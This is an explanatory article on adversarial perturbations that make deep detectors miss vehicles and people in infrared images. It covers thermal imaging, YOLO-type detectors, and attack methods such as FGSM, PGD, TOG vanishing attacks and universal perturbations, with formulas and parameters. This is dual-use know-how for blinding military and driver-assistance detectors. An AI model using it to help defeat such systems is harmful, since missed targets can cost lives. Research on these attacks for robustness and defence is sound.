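# Adversarial perturbations that make deep detectors miss targets in infrared images

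## What does an infrared camera record, and how does a network find a target in it?

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer about an image. In work on infrared images, the wrong answer is usually a missed target, meaning that the detector does not report a vehicle or person in the picture. Adding the pattern to an image produces an adversarial image. Researchers keep the changes small so that a human operator watching the same picture has no reason to suspect anything.

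Researchers first found the weakness in networks that classify ordinary photographs. Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, applied the idea to infrared target detection. In 2024 van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used a single fixed pattern against a detector of military and civilian vehicles. A missed target can lead to deaths in both military use and driving. Armed forces want such detectors because searching camera streams by eye is tedious and exhausting. Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, recommends its sensors to the car industry because they work in total darkness, smoke and most fog.

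### Heat and reflected light

An ordinary camera records reflected light from the sun or a lamp, while a thermal camera mainly records radiation that the scene itself emits. Every object warmer than absolute zero emits infrared radiation, and Planck's law gives the strength and spectrum of that emission. According to *Optical Spectroscopic Imaging for Early Detection of Salinity Stress in Plants* (2025), the emission depends on the object's temperature and its emissivity, which is how well its surface radiates compared with a perfectly black one. Bare metal has a low emissivity, so a polished panel can look colder than a painted panel beside it even when both are at the same temperature.

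Near infrared starts just beyond red light, at about 0.78 micrometres. Objects at everyday temperatures emit almost no near-infrared radiation, so a near-infrared camera needs sunlight or a lamp, and its pictures resemble black-and-white photographs. Thermal cameras operate in the mid-wave band (MWIR, about 3 to 5 micrometres) and the long-wave band (LWIR, about 8 to 14), where air transmits much of the radiation. A surface at 27 °C radiates most strongly near 10 micrometres, in the long-wave band, while an exhaust pipe at 430 °C peaks near 4 micrometres, in the mid-wave band.

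The same vehicle can therefore look different in the two thermal bands, and sunlight adds to the difference. A daytime mid-wave image contains a substantial share of reflected sunlight, whereas thermal emission dominates a long-wave image (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, German Aerospace Center). Mid-wave cameras typically need a cooled sensor, while most long-wave cameras use uncooled microbolometers, which are cheaper and lighter.

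Sunlight affects brightness in a mid-wave infrared image but has little effect in a long-wave one. Van Lier and colleagues, who worked with mid-wave images, trained one detector on daytime recordings and another on nighttime recordings. Brightness also depends on emissivity, which is a surface feature. Osahor and Nasrabadi write that light conditions and surface features have no influence on brightness in an infrared image, but this is roughly right only about light in long-wave images.

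### From radiance to grey levels

Radiance is the strength of the radiation that arrives from a given direction. In a microbolometer camera such as the FLIR Tau 2, each pixel is a tiny plate that warms as it absorbs radiation, which changes its electrical resistance. The camera converts that change into a whole number. *StarDICE IV* (2025), an astronomy paper, describes a Tau 2 that records this number in 14 bits, giving 16,384 possible values. Cameras of this type have no thermal stabilisation, so the raw number also depends on the camera's own temperature, and users have to correct for this through calibration.

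Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Chameleon*, give the formula that converts a raw value S into a temperature T in degrees Celsius:

T = P / ln(R / (S − O) + F) − 273.15

P and R are constants derived from the speed of light, the Boltzmann constant and Planck's constant. O and F are each camera's offset and calibration parameter. With these four numbers, a higher raw value always corresponds to a higher temperature, and two cameras can give comparable readings.

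Some of the variation in the raw values comes from the sensor rather than the scene. Part of this sensor noise changes from frame to frame. Another part, called fixed-pattern noise, stays in place because neighbouring pixels respond slightly differently to the same heat, and it often appears as faint stripes along columns. To reduce it, many thermal cameras periodically close a shutter, record an image of its even surface and subtract the differences between pixels. *Development and Performance of an Instrumentation Laboratory for Infrared Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that after a careful correction of this kind, pixels in images of evenly black-painted paper still differed by up to 0.045 degrees.

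The image then loses detail because screens and most detection pipelines take 8-bit images, so the 16,384 possible raw values must be reduced to 256 grey levels. The simplest conversion stretches the range linearly from the coldest pixel to the hottest. A single hot chimney will then squeeze everything else into a few dark greys, so some users cut off the coldest and hottest one percent of pixels before stretching. Histogram equalisation gives more grey levels to the temperatures that occur most often. Many cameras apply automatic gain control (AGC), which recalculates the mapping for each frame based on its contents. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that AGC often leaves a comb-like histogram with sudden jumps between adjacent grey levels.

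The conversion affects how visible small signals are. If a scene spans 30 degrees and the mapping is linear, one grey level covers about 0.12 degrees, so noise of 0.045 degrees mostly disappears within a single level. If the scene spans only 3 degrees, the same noise spreads over about four levels and the picture looks grainy.

The choice of mapping also changes how well a detector works. Lee and colleagues trained the same networks on the same road scenes, converted in different ways, and compared their mean average precision, scored here from 0 to 100. The detector YOLOX scored 37.9 on raw values scaled linearly over the full 14-bit range, 40.7 after histogram equalisation, 53.5 with the camera maker's own AGC, and 56.0 with a mapping that the network learned. No fixed mapping was best for every detector, as Sparse R-CNN did slightly better with histogram equalisation than with AGC.

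Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, compress this whole chain into one line. For the image region that an object of a given class occupies, they write

G = mean[F(L)] + mean[δ]

where G is the average grey level of the region, L the radiance at each pixel, F everything the camera and its software do to it, and δ an error. They assume that F always rises with radiance. Environmental noise and an adversarial perturbation both enter through δ, so in this model an attack is one more disturbance of the grey levels, though one that somebody has chosen. Zhao and colleagues also observe that cars and people take on quite different absolute grey levels on a clear day, under cloud and at dusk, while the order of brightness between the two stays the same in most images.

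The assumption about F does not hold for every camera. Lenhard and colleagues point out that some surveillance cameras sharpen edges and boost contrast locally, so two equally warm pixels can differ in brightness. Without a record of the mapping, nobody can recover the sensor signal from the 8-bit image.

### How these images differ from photographs

A thermal image has one channel. Detection networks usually begin their training on colour photographs, which have three, so they take three channels as input. Van Lier and colleagues copied the grey image into all three channels, as is usual. The copies add no information, so the network cannot use colour to separate a green vehicle from brown earth.

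Thermal images also have little texture. Print, fabric patterns and paint markings mostly disappear when the surface has one temperature, and the edges of objects tend to be soft. Contrast depends on the difference in radiance between target and background, which can fall to zero. This happens during thermal crossover, typically after sunrise or around dusk, when a vehicle and the ground behind it pass through the same apparent temperature.

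Then there is size. Van Lier and colleagues estimate the width of a vehicle in the image from simple geometry:

width in pixels = f × (|sin α| × length + |cos α| × width) / distance

Here α is the angle from which the camera views the vehicle, and f is the focal length in pixels, which equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. The Tau 2 camera used for Teledyne FLIR's road recordings has 640 by 512 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 45 degrees, so f is about 773. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high, seen from the side, covers roughly 35 by 11 pixels at 100 metres and 12 by 4 pixels at 300 metres.

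Targets of that size are hard for a convolutional network (described below) because it repeatedly shrinks the image. In their survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026) warn that the traces of a target of a handful of pixels can fade or disappear in the deeper layers. They add that standard detectors such as YOLO were not designed for the constraints of infrared imaging. In *A comparison of target detection algorithms*, Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019) grade the difficulty of infrared images by the number of pixels on the target and the local contrast.

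Lenhard and colleagues measured both effects on unperturbed long-wave images of drones. Their reference detector, a version of YOLO, missed 34 percent of drones with an area between 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels and 71 percent of those smaller than 8 × 8. It missed 38 percent of drones when there was no thermal crossover and 65 percent when there was. It also missed 12 percent of drones over water and 68 percent in urban scenes. Lenhard and colleagues caution that these conditions overlap, so the misses cannot be divided among them. Because detectors often miss targets in infrared images without an attack, an experimenter who wants to show that a perturbation caused a miss has to compare the result with the same detector's output on the clean image.

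### A classifier that slides over the frame

A convolutional neural network passes small grids of weights, called filters, over an image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and further layers apply new filters to those maps. The maps become smaller and more abstract with each layer, and the final layers condense them into one or more scores. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the scores agree with the labels people gave the training images.

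The older way to turn such a network into a detector is to train it on chips, small crops that contain either a target or only background. Osahor and Nasrabadi did this with the VGG16 image classifier architecture, using chips of 40 by 74 pixels. More than 13,800 chips contained military targets, and over 5,000 contained clutter, which is background that a detector may confuse with a target. They trained the network on three quarters of the chips and tested it on the rest, where it distinguished targets from clutter with about 99 percent accuracy.

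To search a full frame of 480 by 720 pixels, they moved a window of the same 40 by 74 pixels across it. At every position the network labelled the window 1 for target or 0 for background, and the labels formed a heat map in which a target shows up as a bright patch. When the network mislabels all the windows over a vehicle as background, no patch appears and the system misses the vehicle.

A network that is 99 percent accurate on chips can still raise many false alarms on whole frames. With a step of ten pixels, for instance, the network classifies 2,925 windows in each frame. If it were wrong about one background window in a hundred, it would raise nearly thirty false alarms per frame. The method is also slow because the network has to run once for every window.

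### Detectors that take in the whole image

Newer detectors process the frame once and produce boxes directly. YOLO (short for "you only look once") divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes at every grid point. Many versions start from anchors, template boxes of fixed sizes and proportions that the network shifts and stretches to fit. In Osahor and Nasrabadi's example, four sizes and four proportions give sixteen anchors at each location. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network first picks out areas that may contain an object, and a second network classifies each area and adjusts its box. According to Lenhard and colleagues, YOLO is the usual choice in infrared work on drones.

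YOLOv3, the version that van Lier and colleagues attacked, predicts several numbers for each box. Four of them give the position of its centre, its width and its height. The objectness score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the box contains any object. Class scores estimate which kind of object it is. The confidence of the detection is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class score.

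The raw output contains thousands of boxes, nearly all of them worthless, and two filters reduce them to a short list. The first discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which Lenhard and colleagues set at 0.25. Lowering the threshold keeps more weak targets but also lets in more false alarms. Detectors run at the same threshold can differ in the same way. In their tests, the smaller model YOLOv8s missed 42 percent of drones, and 37 percent of its reports were false. The larger YOLOv8l missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its reports were false.

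Several surviving boxes often surround the same object. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes overlap:

overlap (IoU) = area that both boxes share / area that they cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical ones. Two boxes of 35 by 11 pixels, one shifted five pixels sideways, have an IoU of 0.75. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes neighbouring boxes whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. Researchers also use IoU when they grade a detector, to decide whether a reported box matches the true position of a target.

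### One car, from radiance to a missed box

When a car is 100 metres away at night with its engine running, its bonnet, tyres and exhaust are warmer than the road and send more long-wave radiation to the camera. The microbolometers under the car's image warm up slightly, and the camera records higher 14-bit values there, plus some noise. Automatic gain control (AGC) maps the frame to 256 grey levels, and the car becomes a pale shape of 35 by 11 pixels on a darker background. Software copies the grey image into three channels and passes it to the detector.

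In an invented but realistic example, the best box around the car has an objectness of 0.80 and a "car" class score of 0.90. Its confidence is the product of the two, 0.72, which is far above a threshold of 0.25. Two neighbouring boxes, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.41, also pass the threshold, but non-maximum suppression deletes them as duplicates, so the operator gets one box labelled "car".

Suppose somebody adds a perturbation to the 8-bit image before it reaches the detector. The car is still visible as a pale shape, but the altered pixels change the filter responses in every layer, and the objectness of the best box falls from 0.80 to 0.26. Multiplying that by 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.23, so the software discards the box. A confidence of 0.26 would have been enough to display it, but the viewer sees an empty screen, with no sign that the detector came close.

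To make the detector miss the car, an attack must bring the score of every box around the car below the threshold. If the attack lowered only the highest score, non-maximum suppression would no longer discard the neighbour that scored 0.60, and the detector would report that box instead.

Such a fall can also happen by accident. Lenhard and colleagues show a detector correctly following a drone until the contrast of the whole frame shifts abruptly, apparently because of AGC. The detector then loses the drone, although the drone remains visible in the following frames.

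### What the attacker knows, and which images researchers use

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the scores. This calculation uses gradients, which are also used to train the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and study the boxes and scores that the network returns. Van Lier and colleagues use the term grey-box for partial knowledge. Their own attack is white-box, as is Osahor and Nasrabadi's.

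Much of the experimental work uses a few image collections. The Comanche collection, from which Osahor and Nasrabadi took their chips, contains 10-bit infrared images of ten military targets, each seen from 72 angles five degrees apart. *Minace filter tests on the Comanche IR database* (Casasent and Patnaik, 2007) counts eight targets. The collection's images are often labeled FLIR, which here stands for "forward-looking infrared" and does not refer to the company.

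Teledyne FLIR's ADAS dataset, made for driver-assistance systems, contains 26,442 annotated thermal and visible frames of road scenes, with 15 categories of object. The thermal images come both as 14-bit files without automatic gain control (AGC) and as 8-bit files with it, so researchers can choose how to convert the 14-bit data to 8 bits.

The ATR (automatic target recognition) Algorithm Development Image Database contains mid-wave infrared and visible recordings of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles. A US Army laboratory made the recordings, according to DSIAC, the Pentagon information centre that distributes them. Each vehicle drives in a circle 100 metres across, at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres from the camera, so the camera films it from all sides at every range. Van Lier and colleagues used nine of these vehicles, from a T-72 tank to a pickup truck, at distances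 up to 4,500 metres.

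## How is a perturbation computed that makes the detector miss?

Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from the desired output. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its attack on detectors as training in reverse.

The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list that gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a chip of 40 by 74 pixels, the list has 2,960 entries. Backpropagation, which also supplies gradients during training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the layers.

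### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose a chip x shows a vehicle, its correct label y is "target", and L(x, y) is the loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label. The attacker wants a perturbation η that raises the loss without changing any pixel by more than ε. For small changes, the loss is close to a straight-line function of the pixels:

L(x + η, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

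Here n is the number of pixels, gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i, and ηᵢ is the change to that pixel. The attacker can choose the change to each pixel separately. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full permitted size, which gives

x' = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the whole gradient, and sign() turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived this rule and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Nearly every pixel changes by exactly ε, however small its gradient. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels in an 8-bit image. Some pixels would end up darker than black or brighter than white, so in practice the attacker clips them to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

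The sign function appears because the attacker has limited the largest change to any single pixel. If the attacker instead limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the most effective step follows the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients change more.

FGSM also has a targeted form, which moves the network towards an answer y* that the attacker has chosen. "Targeted" refers here to the chosen answer and has nothing to do with the vehicle. The attacker now lowers the loss for y*, so the plus becomes a minus:

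x' = x − ε × sign(∇L(x, y*))

Osahor and Nasrabadi attacked their infrared chip classifier in this way. Their printed formula uses the same letter for the chosen label and the correct one. Taken literally, it would make the network more certain that it has found a vehicle. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a separate symbol for the chosen label, and the formula must be read that way for the attack to work. For a network with only two classes, target and background, the two forms of FGSM give the same perturbation, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and any change that lowers one raises the other.

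### Why tiny changes add up

A simple model shows how changes of 0.01 can overturn a decision. Replace the network with a scorer that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Let the chip have 2,960 pixels and let every weight have size 0.05, some positive and some negative. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight, each one lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Together they lower it by

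2,960 × 0.0005 = 1.48

If a logistic function (the usual S-shaped curve) converts the score into a probability, an 80 percent probability that a chip is a target drops to 48 percent.

Now let the changes have the same size but random signs. About half of them raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The typical size of the remainder, its standard deviation, is

√2,960 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.027

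The probability then stays between about 79.6 and 80.4 percent. The aligned perturbation is 54 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. Random noise would need changes of about 0.54 per pixel, more than half the brightness range, to move the score by 1.48.

For this reason, random noise makes a good control. Van Lier and colleagues tested uniform noise with the same limit as their trained pattern, and also a copy of the pattern with its pixels shuffled, which keeps every value but changes its position. Both did far less damage than the original pattern. Kim, Hyun and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning-Based Infrared Object Detection*, found that Gaussian noise about sixteen times larger than their perturbations barely affected a detector.

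In Goodfellow and colleagues' general version of the argument, an aligned perturbation moves the score by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even though the limit ε stays the same. For logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by the logistic curve, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the limit. It raised the error rate of such a model, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, from 1.6 to 99 percent, although with a much larger limit of 0.25.

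The formula also implies that changing only the target's pixels moves the score less when the target is small. A car measuring 12 by 4 pixels has only 48 pixels to change, which would move the score by 0.024 with the same weights and limit. A real detector may give each pixel of a small object more weight, and the attacker can also alter the surroundings. Van Lier and colleagues cover the whole frame with their pattern, so it does not depend on the few pixels of a distant vehicle.

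### Where real networks depart from the model

The figure of 1.48 is for a weighted sum, so it does not predict what would happen to Osahor and Nasrabadi's classifier, which is a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are still linear enough for the same reasoning to apply. Many use rectified linear units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero. Designers favor these units because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

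A network of such units consists of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces along the straight line between a clean image and its FGSM version. The two images lay on different pieces, although they would normally lie on the same one if the linear explanation were right. The network was also more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that these results refute the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

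Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also found that some perturbations that raised the loss pointed partly against the loss gradient at the clean image. Perturbations matched this gradient less closely as the permitted changes grew.

These findings suggest that an attacker should not rely on a single gradient, computed at the clean image, across the whole permitted range. Many small changes that work together still have more effect than changes that cancel each other out. An attacker can handle the curvature by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

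### Iterated and projected attacks

The iterated form of FGSM repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here t is the step number, x₀ is the clean image, and Clip moves any pixel that differs from its clean value by more than ε back to that limit. For example, if a pixel has a clean brightness of 0.500, with ε = 0.010 and a step size of 0.004, two upward steps bring it to 0.508. A third would bring it to 0.512, so Clip sets it to 0.510. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.506. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

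Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for this procedure. "Projected" means that after each step the attacker replaces the image with the nearest permitted one. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, this projection is the same as clipping. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit instead of the clean image, which helps it explore more of the permitted range.

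Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The final perturbations differed widely, but nearly all produced about the same loss. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, so a detector with thousands of boxes may behave differently.

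The step size is a practical choice. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, divide the limit by the number of steps, so no pixel can change by more than the limit. Chow and colleagues take ten steps of 0.008 with a limit of 0.031, or about eight grey levels. Without clipping, these steps could change a pixel by 0.08 in total, so a pixel can reach the limit early and still change direction in later steps.

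Repeated steps fit the perturbation closely to one network, which can weaken its effect on others. Dong and colleagues counter this with momentum, a running total of earlier gradients:

vₜ₊₁ = μ × vₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

The attacker then steps in the direction sign(vₜ₊₁). The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep, and with μ = 0 the method is the ordinary iterated attack. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values, and dividing by it stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. In tests on photographs, perturbations computed for the classifier Inception v3 fooled a related network, Inception v4, in 49 percent of cases with momentum and 23 percent without it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still starts from FGSM, its iterated form and momentum.

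DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It approximates the network by a linear function near the current image, finds the nearest boundary between two classes and moves the image there. Because the approximation is imperfect, it repeats this until the label changes. For a linear score f with weights w, where the boundary lies at f = 0, a single step is enough:

η = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖₂²

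The bars with the subscript 2 denote Euclidean length. According to Osahor and Nasrabadi, DeepFool changes the label with smaller perturbations than FGSM does.

The Carlini-Wagner attack puts size and success into one formula. In the version that Dong and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the image x' that minimises

λ × ‖x' − x‖ − L(x', y)

A large λ penalises changes to the image heavily, and a small λ favours a high loss. Carlini and Wagner designed versions for three measures of perturbation size: the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean length and the largest change to any pixel. Dong and colleagues point out that the formula does not guarantee a result within a limit set beforehand. With FGSM or PGD, the researcher fixes the perturbation's size and measures how often the attack succeeds, whereas with DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, the researcher searches for a successful perturbation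 and then measures its size.

### Four losses for making a target disappear

The step rules above also work for detectors, but the attacker needs a different loss because every box around the vehicle must fall below the confidence threshold. In the table, Cᵢ is the objectness of box i and pᵢ is its highest class score.

| Loss | Formula | Attacker's aim | Sufficient result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background class of a chip classifier (Osahor and Nasrabadi) | −log P | Lower it | The chip counts as background |
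| Cross-entropy on one chosen true box (Kim and colleagues) | −log P(correct class) | Raise it | A wrong class for that one object |
| Sum of all confidence scores | Σ Cᵢpᵢ | Lower it | A small total |
| Training loss with an empty target set (Chow and colleagues) | −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ) | Lower it | Low objectness in every box |

Osahor and Nasrabadi computed their perturbation on a chip and then placed the altered chip in the full frame. The sliding window covers the same vehicle at several offsets. A window shifted by ten pixels contains only part of the altered chip and some unaltered background. The loss accounts for only one window position, so the perturbation is not guaranteed to cause a miss at neighbouring positions.

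Kim and colleagues, at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, wanted a method that did not depend on the type of detector. Many earlier attacks exploited the region proposal network, which two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN have but one-stage detectors lack. They therefore applied ten attacks designed for classifiers, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, to one ground-truth box per image. They tried attacking a random box, the box nearest the centre and the largest box. Attacking the largest did the most harm, which they attribute to the amount of image information in a large box.

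Their loss leaves out the other objects in the frame and does not specifically reward a miss. If the detector calls a car a bicycle, the cross-entropy for "car" rises, but the operator still sees a box. In their example images, the attacked detector missed one person, but it also labelled the rear of a car as a person and a large building as a car. *An Optimized Global Disturbance Adversarial Attack Method for Infrared Object Detection* (Dai and Jiang, 2023) also counts wrong labels and new false targets as successes. Neither attack is purely a vanishing attack, and a drop in average precision does not measure how many targets disappeared.

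Adding up the confidence scores includes every box in the loss, but the boxes with the highest scores, which most need lowering, can have the least influence on the gradient. In YOLOv3, the objectness C is the output of a logistic function, which is nearly flat close to 1. Its slope is C × (1 − C), which is 0.16 for a box with an objectness of 0.80 and only 0.0099 for a box at 0.99. A penalty of −log(1 − C) avoids this problem because its slope with respect to the network's raw output is C, which is 0.80 and 0.99 for the same two boxes.

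### Targeted objectness gradient

This logarithmic penalty is what remains of the detector's own training loss when the attacker declares the image empty. For YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues write the training loss as

L = L_obj + λ_noobj × L_noobj + λ_loc × L_loc + L_prob

The term L_obj penalises low objectness in boxes that should contain an object, while L_noobj penalises high objectness in boxes that should not. L_loc measures errors in the position and size of boxes, and L_prob measures errors in their class. The two λ factors weight the terms they multiply.

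In the vanishing version of targeted objectness gradient (TOG), the attacker replaces the list of true objects with an empty one, written ∅. No box is then responsible for an object, so L_obj, L_loc and L_prob are all zero. Only L_noobj is left:

L(x; ∅, W) = −λ_noobj × [log(1 − C₁) + log(1 − C₂) + … + log(1 − C_S)]

W stands for the detector's fixed weights and S for the number of candidate boxes. The attack reduces confidence by lowering objectness, without directly changing the class scores. In the earlier example of a car whose objectness drops from 0.80 to 0.26, the penalty for the best box falls from 1.61 to 0.30, leaving out the constant factor. The duplicate boxes around the car add their own penalties, so the attack lowers those as well.

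The TOG update is PGD with this loss:

x'ₜ₊₁ = Π[x'ₜ − α × sign(∂L(x'ₜ; ∅, W) / ∂x'ₜ)]

Here x'ₜ is the adversarial image after t steps, and the fraction is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. The minus sign lowers the loss, since the attacker wants the detector to report the image as empty. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its clean value. The constant λ_noobj does not affect the result because the sign function discards it.

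Chow and colleagues start from the clean image, run the detector after every step, and stop when it detects nothing or when they reach the step limit. Stopping this early may leave the strongest box just below the threshold, so an operator who lowers the threshold a little might see the target again.

The same update can produce other errors if the attacker changes the loss. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) distinguishes vanishing attacks from fabrication attacks, which produce false objects, and mislabelling attacks, which keep the boxes but change their classes. For fabrication, Chow and colleagues use the detector's output on the clean image as the list of objects and increase the training loss. For mislabelling, they replace the labels in that list with wrong ones and lower the loss.

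### From one image to every image

An image-specific attack has to start again for each new frame. Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, while a camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds for each. A universal perturbation moves the work to an earlier stage. The attacker looks for one pattern η that makes the loss low on average over a set of training images:

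minimise the mean of L(x + η; ∅, W) over all x, with no entry of η larger than ε

In practice, the attacker works through the training images a few at a time. For each image x, the algorithm adds the current pattern, computes the TOG gradient and updates the pattern:

η ← Clip(η − α × sign(∂L(x + η; ∅, W) / ∂η))

This time Clip keeps every entry of η between −ε and ε. The procedure ends after a set number of passes or once the detector misses a chosen share of the objects in the training images. Chow and colleagues used 12,800 images and 50 passes. The computation took eight hours for one of their detectors, but adding the finished pattern to a new image took about 0.0014 seconds.

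The averaging happens because each step is tiny. With steps of 0.0001 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel needs 314 net steps to get from zero to the limit. Suppose each training image contributes one step, and 60 percent of these steps brighten a given pixel while 40 percent darken it. The pixel then reaches the limit after about 1,600 images. If the steps are evenly split, they mostly cancel, and after 1,600 images the pixel has typically moved only 40 steps, or 0.004. The pattern therefore keeps changes that help on many images and mostly loses those that help on only one.

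Van Lier and colleagues applied this procedure to infrared video. They set the limit to 8/255, started the pattern from random values within it, and trained the pattern for 24 passes over every fifth frame, about 360 frames per video. They also flipped, shifted and zoomed the frames during training, as they had when training the detector. A pattern that worked only for a vehicle of one size in one place would have done badly on these altered frames.

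Their pattern covers all three input channels of YOLOv3, which hold copies of the same grey image, and the training can change each copy differently. A single-channel camera file could not store such a pattern, so the attacker would have to add it after the software has copied the image.

Chow and colleagues call the universal version a black-box attack because applying the finished pattern requires no queries to the detector. But computing the pattern requires the detector's weights, so it is a white-box attack unless the attacker uses the pattern against a different, unknown detector.

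### Filtering the perturbation by frequency

None of these updates requires neighbouring pixels to change in similar ways, and the resulting perturbation often looks like fine grain. Grain has a high spatial frequency, meaning that its brightness varies quickly across the image, while a broad shadow has a low one. Van Lier and colleagues note that their pattern adds high frequencies that camera optics might not normally let through. An attacker can control a perturbation's frequencies by splitting it into waves with a Fourier transform, multiplying each wave by a factor H that depends on its frequency f, and converting the result back into pixels.

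Yu and Qi (2026) filter their perturbation by frequency and call the filter band-pass. A band-pass filter keeps a middle range and suppresses both slow and rapid variation. The formula they print, however, has the form of a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and suppresses only the rapid kind. The two are easy to tell apart at frequency zero, which represents a uniform change in brightness. A standard low-pass filter is

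H(f) = exp(−f² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the factor falls. At f = 0 it equals 1, so a uniform change passes through untouched. A band-pass filter has its peak at some higher frequency and a factor at or near zero for f = 0.

A low-pass filter leaves soft blotches and can make the whole frame slightly lighter or darker. A band-pass filter removes both effects and leaves texture of medium coarseness. The low-pass filter above keeps every pixel's change within the perturbation limit, because it replaces each change with a weighted average of the changes around it. A band-pass filter subtracts some of the neighbouring changes, so it can push a pixel over the limit. The attacker then has to clip again, which brings back some of the frequencies that the filter removed.

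Either filter can also weaken the attack. Where the gradient has opposite signs in adjacent pixels, smoothing averages the changes towards zero, so the contributions that add up in the linear example are partly lost. Reproducing Yu and Qi's results requires knowing which filter their program applied, because the name and the formula describe different perturbations.

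## How are the success and the size of an attack measured?

Researchers measure an attack on a detector by how much it damages the detector's output and how much it changes the image. They need both measures because anyone can defeat a detector by turning the whole image grey. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a stronger perturbation usually succeeds more often but is also easier to see.

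### Hits, misses and false alarms

To grade a detector, a program compares its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real targets. Under the usual rule, which *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) takes from an older benchmark, two boxes match if their IoU is above 0.5. A target with a match is a true positive (TP), and a target without one is a false negative (FN), or miss. A reported box that matches no target is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. If several boxes match the same target, *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) keeps the highest-scoring box and counts the others as false alarms.

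Three ratios follow from these counts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall does not depend on false alarms, so a detector that covers the frame with boxes can have a recall close to 1. A detector whose only detection is correct has a precision of 1, even if it misses every other target. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

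The matching rule allows less position error on small targets. Suppose a distant car measures 12 by 4 pixels and the detector reports a box of the same size, two pixels too far right and one pixel too low. The boxes share 30 pixels and together cover 66, so their IoU is 0.45. An operator would see a box on the car, but the program records a miss and a false alarm. For a car of 35 by 11 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.75, which counts as a match.

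Some of the misses in an attack experiment may therefore be boxes that moved. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) studies patches on people in ordinary photographs and divides the failures into omission (no box at all), substitution (a box around the patch) and displacement (a box somewhere else). The detector YOLO11s failed in 78.3 percent of the images counted, and 72.8 percent were omissions. GDINO-Tiny, a detector that takes a text prompt, failed in 62.1 percent of street scenes from a dataset not used to train the patch, but only 8.8 percent were omissions. A vanishing attack aims for omissions, so a figure that combines all three kinds of failure can greatly overstate its success.

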